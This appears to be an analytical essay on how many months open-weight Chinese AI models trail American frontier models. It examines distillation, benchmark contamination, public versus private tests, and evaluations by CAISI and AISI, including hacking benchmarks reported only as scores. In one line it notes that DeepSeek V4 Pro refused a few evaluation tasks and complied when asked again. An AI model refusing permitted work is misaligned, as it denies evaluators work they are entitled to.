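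In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (February 2026) attributed a large part of open models' progress to distillation, but expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. By August, Lambert's Interconnects did not consider distillation a major factor. Z.ai said it made GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2 by extending the later stages of training, with more varied tasks and more computing power. A developer can't copy those tasks, or the systems needed to run them, from another model's answers.

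A matched score that comes from distillation usually reflects some real ability. If an open model has learned from a closed one how to find security flaws in new software, a defender faces the same danger as if the open model's developer had worked out the method alone. The ability may be narrower, however, because the follower learns only from the kinds of task it asked about. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, the student models trained on answers written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, but their gains were still mostly limited to the test.

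Distillation also makes a short lag a poor guide to whether the follower could take the lead, because the follower has to wait until the stronger model is available. If leaders kept their best models private for longer, or blocked attempts to collect the models' reasoning, the lag could grow even if the follower's own research went as well as before.

### Writing new questions

The simplest way to detect contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and kept the new problems private.

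Three checks suggest that the new test was no harder than GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models too early to have trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. The pattern was clearest in the Phi and Mistral families, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions in each test and scores around 70%, the standard error of the difference is nearly two points, so an eight-point drop is unlikely to be noise. Models that trailed GPT-4 at the time were therefore sometimes further behind than their GSM8K scores suggested.

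Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell six points, but it still solved more than half of them. The leaders' small drops don't prove that their training data were clean. A strong model can solve school-level problems whether or not it has seen them before, so contamination adds little to its score.

Contamination explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the old questions tended to lose more, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it on similar data, or that developers sometimes choose a final version by its test score.

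Changing the numbers in existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GSM8K and counted logical errors. The small model Gemma 2 2B made such errors on 6% more of the altered questions, while the difference for GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B was only about 1%. Two other small models did slightly better on the altered questions. Score inflation therefore varies a lot between models, and knowing that a model is open-weight or Chinese is not enough to predict it.

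Testing a model on new questions of the same kind doesn't reveal every form of score inflation. In the MuSR experiment, scores rose as much on unseen questions as on those with duplicates, so a twin test would have shown no drop. Detecting this kind of gain requires a different test of the same ability.

### Renewing the test

Some tests add new tasks regularly, so an analyst can test a model using only tasks created after its training. SWE-bench-Live adds tasks every month. SWE-rebench, which collects tasks automatically, had more than 21,000 by late 2025, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

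Others release a whole new version from time to time. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores on the old and new versions of a test from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
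| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was seven points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version and 19 points behind on the new one. Gemini's score fell partly because the new tasks are harder, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code. But if the new version had reduced every model's odds of success by the same factor, Gemini would have scored about 39%, not 26%.

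Training aimed at tests like the old version could explain the difference. The new grading rules put more weight on thoroughness, so they could also explain it if the models that fell most are less thorough. In either case, a lag measured on the old version would have been a poor guide to performance on the new one.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing results across tests to see whether scores on one test rose unusually after that test was published. This check needs no new questions and could help show when scores became inflated, though scores might rise in the same way if developers suddenly became interested in training for that skill.

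The fairest way to measure time-to-match is to test the leader's old model and the follower's new one on the same questions, written after both models finished training so that neither could have trained on them. This is often impossible once the leader has withdrawn the old model, which is one reason to measure lags on private tests as well.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has had a test of roughly this kind. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated computer networks for testing hacking skills. That puts it four to five months behind, compared with about two months on the Progress Index when its weights were released. Inflated public scores might explain part of the difference, but Moonshot had also deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. Much of a model's progress can evidently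 be real even if it recalls hidden test rules.

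## Lags on public tests and on private tests

If training on published questions makes followers look closer than they are, lags should be longer on private tests, whose questions are unpublished. *How far behind are open models?* found that in May 2026 the best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. Ihle (2026), who runs WeirdML, one of the private tests, posted the results on May 28.

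### How the study measured the lags

The study covers 17 tests, nine public and eight private. Its authors also checked where the scores came from:

| | One independent tester ran every model the same way | The scores have some other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Private tests | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |

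On most tests, the authors set thresholds five percentage points apart. When an open model first crossed a threshold, they counted the months since the first closed model had crossed it, and assigned that lag to the open model's release date. They counted each pair of models only once per test. This gave about 110 data points, and they drew one smoothed curve through the points from public tests and another through those from private tests.

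A single strong release can supply many of these points, so the curves are less certain than they would be if each point came from a different release. The lags are measured from fixed thresholds, so they can also be longer than a model's own delay. On ARC-AGI-2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a lag of about ten months in January 2026 because it was the first open model to pass a threshold that had first been passed about ten months earlier. Its own score was higher than that threshold and less than ten months behind.

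Few tests had covered every important model. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, made the first judgements about which data points to reject because of these gaps. The authors then overruled some of its judgements, always to restore a point Opus had rejected. They published the data, the code and the reasons for each decision, so anyone can recalculate the lags without the restored points.

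Both curves have a low point around January 2025 and rise after it. The two groups have no tests in common, so the authors take the shared pattern as a sign that the trend is real. Counting only Chinese open models makes little difference to the lag from July 2024 onward, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but makes it notably longer before then.

### Do followers train more for public tests?

The authors suspect that developers of open models leave some test questions in their training data, train for the tests, or both. They think the same probably happens to a lesser extent with private tests, since developers train on the kinds of task that tests tend to contain. If so, even the lags measured on private tests are too short.

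Epoch AI gives a similar explanation in its May 2026 study of open-weight models, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low. This may not be independent evidence, because Epoch AI's study came out a day later. Interconnects also presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to attribute their success to that alone.

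The midpoints of the two ranges are nine months and five months, a difference of four months. If leaders gain two points a month on a test, inflation would have to raise followers' scores by eight points more than leaders' scores to explain the whole difference. Eight points is as large as the biggest drops Zhang and colleagues found when they rewrote GSM8K. If leaders gain one point a month, four points would be enough. Inflation could therefore explain the whole difference, but only if it were fairly large and common.

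Other explanations would also produce a longer lag on private tests:

| Explanation | Effect on the measured lags |
|---|---|
| Followers train more for public tests | Public lag too short |
| Followers' public scores come more often from the developers themselves | Public lag too short |
| Private tests require different skills | Both lags may be right |
| Outside companies run open models badly | Private lag too long |
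| Leaders have had access to private questions | Private lag too long |
| Private tests leave out more of the followers' models | Private lag too long |

### Different skills and different sources of scores

Most of the public tests cover school subjects, competition mathematics, science and programming. The private tests, which include WeirdML, the two ARC tests and SimpleBench (trick questions about everyday situations), contain more unfamiliar tasks. Closed models could really be further ahead on unfamiliar tasks, even if nobody had trained on any test.

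The authors also grouped the tests by skill and found the longest lag in reasoning. All three reasoning tests are private, so the data can't show whether privacy or the type of task matters more. The authors think it is probably privacy. That may be right, but a public reasoning test with a short lag would have made it much more convincing.

The groups also differ in who produced the scores. About 70% of the GSM8K scores and most of the MMLU scores come from developers' own reports. For Humanity's Last Exam, the main data source had almost no Chinese open models, so the authors added five by hand from public or self-reported results. Every open-model crossing on that test comes from those five. If their developers chose favourable settings, the measured lag on public tests is too short even if the training data contained no test questions.

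Older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU had little room left for new crossings by 2026, so the recent part of the public curve probably depends more on newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench takes submitted scores from different set-ups. Comparing only the six tests with consistent, independent scores would avoid this mix of set-ups, but the public and private tests would still measure different skills, because the three public ones cover mathematics and science.

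### Outside hosting

People who want to keep their test questions private often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and pay an outside company that promises not to store data. According to the study, WeirdML, METR and FrontierMath test Chinese models this way. Some companies run open-weight models better than others, and software faults at the hosting company can slightly lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. This would mainly affect private tests, since people running a public test have no questions to protect.

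The study doesn't measure this effect, but we can estimate how large it would have to be. At 14 ECI points a year, four months of progress is 4.7 points. By Epoch AI's formula, that is the difference between 50% and 59% on WeirdML. On METR's tests, where horizons double every 3.6 months, four months of progress more than doubles the horizon. A careful tester would probably notice errors that large. A fault that lowered a WeirdML score by two percentage points would be much easier to miss, and would add a little under a month to the lag.

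Epoch AI's May data could help test this, because they list DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 both under their usual names and as run by the hosting companies Fireworks or Together. The index gives each model a single combined score, but comparing the two sets of runs on the same test would show how much the host affects the results.

The explanation fits the ARC tests less well, because ARC Prize's policy is to test an open model through another company's service only if the model's developer doesn't offer its own.

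### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns FrontierMath's original 300 problems. Epoch AI planned to hold back the solutions to 50 problems. OpenAI has agreed verbally not to train on the material.

To check whether the access helped OpenAI anyway, Epoch AI compares scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on held-out problems. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and those for GPT-5.2 Pro from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

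| Model | Part of the test | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, which is the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. Those problems may be easier.

The result for Tiers 1–3 is less reassuring. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems, which leaves only 53 for comparison, and it has seen the questions for those too. The standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points, so the ten-point gap could easily be chance, but a comparison this imprecise could just as easily miss a real ten-point advantage. Testing an Anthropic or Google model on the same two sets would help, because if it also scored ten points lower on the held-out problems, they are probably just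 harder.

The study also used FrontierMath scores from a faulty version of the test, because it came out two weeks before a June 2026 update. That update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors probably lowered both sides' scores, and it is hard to predict which side's dates would move more if the scores were corrected.

### Private questions on developers' computers

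Testing a closed model means sending the questions to a service that its developer controls or authorises, so ARC calls its test set semi-private. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 120 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2 have been "exposed to commercial APIs", the services through which software sends requests to a model. Another 120 tasks are fully private, but ARC uses them for a competition, not to rank commercial models.

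According to the study, leaders receive these tasks when their models are tested on their own services, while open models are tested on the services of outside companies, which receive the tasks instead. Any leak would therefore help the leaders more and make the measured lag on private tests too long. ARC Prize's policy reduces this imbalance, because developers of open models also receive the tasks if ARC tests the models through those developers' services. ARC also requires every company to agree not to retain the data. A developer that broke the agreement would still have to work out the answers, since the tester doesn't send them.

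A private curve without FrontierMath and the ARC tests would show how much these concerns matter. It would still include WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons and FictionLiveBench, a test of understanding long stories.

### Missing models on private tests

Private tests are also more likely to lack results for some of the followers' models, which would lengthen the lag measured on them. A reader noted in a comment on the study that the last Chinese model METR had evaluated was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025.

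The same reader asked about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had scored at 46% on ARC-AGI-2. The study leaves that score out because CAISI's settings differ from ARC's. With a similar official score, the model would have been about five months behind on the thresholds that leaders first crossed in November 2025, and eight to nine months behind on lower ones. One of the study's authors agreed with this calculation and said that such scores could affect the results. One more test run could therefore have added lags to the private-test curve that fall within the range seen on public tests.

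### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI has run two tests of the same broad skill, software engineering: SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench.

CAISI describes the PortBench result as significantly lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. The assessment's results table leaves out Opus 4.6, but CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro lists Opus 4.6 at 60%. Scores in the two reports seem comparable, since the rounded scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both software tests are the same in each report.

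The table compares GLM-5.2's odds of success with those of four American models.

| American model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | Its odds compared with GLM-5.2's | PortBench (private) | Its odds compared with GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 1.2 times | 60% | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 1.4 times | 78.0% | 5.0 times |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 2.8 times | 80.1% | 5.6 times |
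| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 2.2 times | 60.7% | 2.2 times |

Compared with GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 does far worse on the private test, PortBench, than on the public one, SWE-bench Verified, as we would expect if Z.ai had trained for the public test. But GLM-5.2 is equally far behind Claude Opus 4.8 on both. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and trails it by 17 points on PortBench, so an American model shows the same pattern as GLM-5.2. Either Anthropic's score on the public test is inflated too, or GPT-5.5 is especially good at rewriting programs in another language, which is what PortBench tests.

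Poor hosting is an unlikely explanation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. Those tests use short questions, so they might not reveal a fault that affects long programming tasks, but GLM-5.2 did well on SWE-bench Verified, which also requires long programming tasks. Settings do affect scores, though, as CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

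CAISI doesn't give a lag in months for PortBench, and its table has no older American models to calculate one from. The large score gap may not mean a long lag, because the best score in the two reports rose quickly, from 60% for Opus 4.6 in February to 80% for Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.2 still hadn't matched Opus 4.6 on PortBench 4.3 months after Opus 4.6's release, so its lag was longer than that.

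CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025. Counting from that date gives a lag of about six months. Z.ai says its model falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would put it no more than two months behind Anthropic.

In hacking, GLM-5.2 does not do clearly worse on one evaluator's tests than on another's. CAISI, using mainly public tests, found it similar to Opus 4.6. AISI found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises in simulated networks, which is why AISI gives its lag as a range of four to seven months. The length of a hacking task may affect the measured lag more than who wrote the task.

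### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct check would be to write one large set of questions, divide it at random, publish half and keep the other half private. Testers would later run both developers' new models on both halves with the same software, host and computing budget. The calculation is:

follower's extra inflation = (follower's public score − follower's private score) − (leader's public score − leader's private score)

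Suppose the leader scores 72% on the public half and 70% on the private half, and the follower scores 70% and 62%. The follower's drop is six points larger than the leader's. If the leader gains two points a month, this would make the public lag about three months too short. A real difference in skills would not explain the extra drop, because both halves test the same skill. Neither would a bad host, because it would lower the follower's score on both halves.

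Such a test would have to be large. With 200 questions in each half, the standard error of the six-point result would be about 6.5 points if chance affected each model's scores independently. With 1,000 questions in each half, it would be 2.9 points.

The ARC tests already have public and semi-private sets, and ARC Prize watches the gap between them for signs of training on the questions. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company Poetiq found that many models did significantly worse on the semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, this is partly because the public tasks are easier. The sets in ARC-AGI-2 are much closer in difficulty, so breaking down the gap by developer would be informative. However, 120 semi-private tasks are too few to detect a difference of a few points.

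The test set-up would have to be the same for every developer, because it can affect scores. Chollet and colleagues report that software from Poetiq, which makes a model check and revise its answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%.

Testers could also keep measuring the lag on a private test after its makers publish it. If the lag then shortened for new models, while lags on similar tests that were still private stayed the same, the likely cause would be training on the published questions, since the test would require the same skills as before. Testers would need to keep using the same hosts and testing as many of the followers' models as before.

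## Why different tests give the same two developers different lags

DeepSeek announced V4 Pro as a preview on April 24, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Estimates of how far the model trailed the American frontier range from about two months to more than eight:

| Yardstick | Where V4 Pro stood | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek reported | level with GPT-5.4 (March 5) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5) | 1.6 to 2.6 months |
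| Artificial Analysis index | level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 17) | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical report | DeepSeek's own overall estimate | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | 5.0 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29, 2025) | more than 6.8 months |
| CAISI's overall estimate | level with GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | about 8 months |
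| ECI | just below GPT-5 | 8.6 months |

The first row's comparison is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results, and the second row's is yaroslavvb's. The ECI lag comes from the scores Epoch AI published with its finding about GPT-4's long lead. V4 Pro scored 149.7, and GPT-5 was the first American model to score at least that much, with 150.0.

CAISI and Epoch AI therefore match V4 Pro with the same American model, although they use different formulas and CAISI built five of its nine tests itself. Both also place GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, slightly below V4 Pro. This agreement is some evidence that the eight-month lag is not just a quirk of CAISI's tests.

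### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time. It also fitted one straight line to the record-setting American models and another to the Chinese ones. The American line was about eight months ahead.

The distance between the lines compares the two countries, so it depends on which Chinese models CAISI had tested. CAISI calls V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but three Chinese models released earlier in April score higher on the ECI. The best of them, Kimi K2.6, scores 151.4. Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to reach that score, in November 2025. China was therefore 5.2 months behind on the ECI on April 24, while DeepSeek was 8.6 months behind.

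CAISI tried to test every model under the same conditions. It ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and used one standard agent program for all the practical tasks. Each model had a budget of 1 million weighted tokens per task for PortBench and the hacking test, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. As CAISI explains in its assessment of GLM-5.2, each token the model writes counts in full, each new input token counts for 23%, and every input token, new or not, counts for another 2%.

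The last part matters because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones, and sends a total of 10 million tokens of input over all its turns. These count as 200,000, 69,000 and 200,000 weighted tokens respectively, and their sum of 469,000 is almost the whole SWE-bench budget. A model that works in many small steps could therefore use up its budget sooner than one that works in a few large steps.

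CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. One of its charts is less neutral, because it shows the tests DeepSeek reported next to only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro trails, but the eight-month estimate uses all of CAISI's tests.

Even when tests are chosen in advance, it's still unclear which ones belong in the set. CAISI used eight tests to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but only four of them are among the nine tests for V4 Pro. The three tests on which V4 Pro is furthest behind GPT-5.5 (ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond) are all additions. CAISI had a good reason to change the set, since all seven models in the earlier evaluation scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro. But the change probably made DeepSeek look further behind than the old tests would have.

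The earlier evaluation also included GPT-5, which allows a direct comparison on the four tests that CAISI kept:

| Test | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro did better on all four tests. The differences on the last three could be noise, but the 11-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is too large to be chance, though it could be due to a change in CAISI's set-up between the two evaluations. V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 is also higher than the leaders' scores when GPT-5 came out.

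If V4 Pro is only level with GPT-5 overall, it must be well behind GPT-5 on some of the other tests, most likely hacking and PortBench. That is plausible because GPT-5 was strong at hacking for its time, solving 73.5% of Cybench, an older hacking test, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40%. But CAISI's results table for V4 Pro leaves out GPT-5, so readers cannot check the comparison behind the eight-month lag.

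CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is another reason to treat the figure as approximate. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both models took. On the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 leads 39% to 32%. Under CAISI's formula, with equal weights for domains, these differences amount to roughly 30 points of ability. The American frontier gained 460 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, about 54 a month, so 30 points is little more than half a month of progress.

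Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5. By the time it tested GLM-5.2, CAISI had changed its set of tests again, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding a new hacking test, and its use of "similar" is loose in both cases. If V4 Pro also belongs near GPT-5.2, its lag was 4.4 months. The ECI supports the longer lag implied by the match with GPT-5, but CAISI's evidence alone seems compatible with anything from about four to nine months.

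### Short hacking tasks and simulated networks

AISI got two lags for V4 Pro in cybersecurity alone. The shorter one comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

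The longer lag comes from simulated company networks, where the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, V4 Pro did not get as far on average as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best American model at hacking when it came out, so V4 Pro's true lag was longer than that.

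GLM-5.2 also lags further on the network than on the short tasks. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, which puts it 4.3 months behind. On the network, "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which puts it 6.7 months behind.

In these comparisons, the same evaluator tested the same models in the same field, so the extra months probably come from the length of the task. But AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. It also treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them.

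The open models still matched the same American models when AISI raised the token limit 20-fold, to 50 million per task, and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI says it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. V4 Pro refused a few tasks, but repeating the request usually got it to comply.

### Kimi K3 on different yardsticks

Kimi K3's lag differs between indexes even when the matching rule stays the same. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the model between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same method gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI.

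The essay also measures the distance between trend lines, which is 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 on the ECI. Switching from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI adds at least three months under either method, while switching from the nearest better release to trend lines adds 1.7 months on either index, so the choice of index matters about twice as much here as the choice of method.

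Other yardsticks widen the range further. The lags below run from the first American model known to have scored higher to July 16, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service:

| Yardstick | American model with a higher score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding ranking | none | none |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 1.2 months |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Mythos Preview, April 7 | at least 3.3 months |
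| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5 | 4.4 months |
| FrontierMath | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | at least 7.1 months |

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Arena users preferred the web pages Kimi K3 built to those built by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline was fair for that kind of work, but on FrontierMath, Kimi K3 still trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

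Moonshot's own results could support either view. The company published scores on 35 tests: 12 on images, 12 on agent tasks, eight on coding and three on knowledge. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. GPT-5.6 Sol was only a week old, so counting each test equally would suggest that Moonshot had caught up with OpenAI. But the essay points out that none of the tests covers hacking, long texts or really hard mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index also leans towards agent tasks and coding, which helps to explain why it shows a short lag.

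Kimi K3 is clearly weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, both from April. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 cases, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average.

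On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. Kimi K3 had therefore matched those models if the threshold is completing the attack at least once, but it was still well behind if the threshold is their average number of steps. Someone defending a network might care more about the single success, since an attacker can try again.

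Interconnects judged that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months. That range fits the middle of the table reasonably well, but it would be a poor guide to the lag in web design or research mathematics.

### Coding, mathematics, hacking and spatial reasoning

Dborin's comparison of 18 measures showed that followers have made the most progress in coding. Their results still vary from one coding task to another. Kimi K3 led on web-page tasks, while V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did badly at rewriting programs on PortBench.

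In mathematics, too, the models now score nearly the same on competition problems but still differ on research-level ones, as Kimi K3's result on FrontierMath shows. On the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the three best open-weight models scored 34–36% in April, while GPT-5.5 scored 44%.

Estimates of the lag vary less for hacking than for general ability. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a hacking-only version of its index. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically for this kind of work.

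The two estimates may agree less well than they seem to, depending on the date from which Epoch AI measured the lag. If it counted back from the August announcement, GLM-5.3 was at the American level of mid-January to mid-February. But AISI had already found that the older GLM-5.2 matched a February model on its short tasks. In that case, Epoch AI's hacking index is either harder on Z.ai's models or more like AISI's long exercises. If Epoch AI counted back from October, GLM-5.3 was at the American level of March or April, and the two results are consistent.

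The lag in spatial reasoning is about seven months on Epoch AI's furniture assembly test. Epoch AI says the idea came from a staff outing, where employees laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The later benchmark uses 60 photos from three builds.

The best score on the 60-photo spatial reasoning test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or 5.2 points a month. If leaders improved steadily, a seven-month lag means the best open-weight model was about 36 points behind. With so few photos, the difference between two scores near the middle of the scale has a standard error of about nine points. At this rate of improvement, that is less than two months of progress, so the lag is real even though the test is small. The same error would be a serious problem on a test where scores rose slowly.

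Kimi K2 Thinking had equally uneven results in late 2025. In CAISI's figures, it matched GPT-5 on the SMT mathematics test, so its lag there was at most three months. On Cybench it scored below Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months old. Its lag on the ECI was 6.7 months. According to a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, METR measured a time horizon of 58 minutes for a Kimi K2 model from that November, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released more than eight months earlier.

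Estimates from the autumn of 2026 are no closer together. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on the Progress Index but four to five months behind on AISI's simulated networks. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

### How much each cause explains

V4 Pro's longest lag is 8.6 months, on the ECI, and its shortest is 2.2 months, on the Artificial Analysis index. Both count from the first American model with at least the same score, so the matching rule explains none of the 6.4-month difference. Changing the rule can still alter either lag a lot, as the estimates below show. The estimates are rough and overlap, so they can't be added together.

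| Cause | Possible effect on V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|
| Uneven strengths, which each set of tests weights differently | at least 4 months |
| Matching rule and choice of American model | up to 3.6 months |
| Settings and token budgets | probably less than 1 month |
| Chance | about half a month on CAISI's scale, more on the ECI |

The lags differ mainly because a model can be stronger in some areas than in others. V4 Pro matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's mathematics tests, which puts it at most 2.6 months behind. On AISI's networks, it was more than 6.8 months behind. The difference is over four months, about two thirds of the whole spread.

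The tests DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro give a lag of about two months, and so do the tests that Artificial Analysis chose and ran itself. DeepSeek may have reported only the tests on which V4 Pro did best, but that wouldn't explain Artificial Analysis's result. More likely, both sets give a short lag because they lean towards the coding and agent tasks that Chinese developers have worked on hardest.

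Models seem to improve quickly on such tasks with further training. In July DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, the smaller model it had released alongside V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the update, which kept the same architecture, scored ten points higher on its index than the original V4 Flash and six points higher than V4 Pro. Because a smaller model could overtake a larger one on this index in three months, the index probably gives shorter lags than one that depends more on broad knowledge or difficult mathematics.

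Training aimed at public tests could explain some of the differences. *How far behind are open models?* found lags about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. But CAISI's results for V4 Pro don't consistently follow that pattern. The model did badly on the public CTF-Archive-Diamond, and its lag on the non-public ARC-AGI-2 was perhaps only five months.

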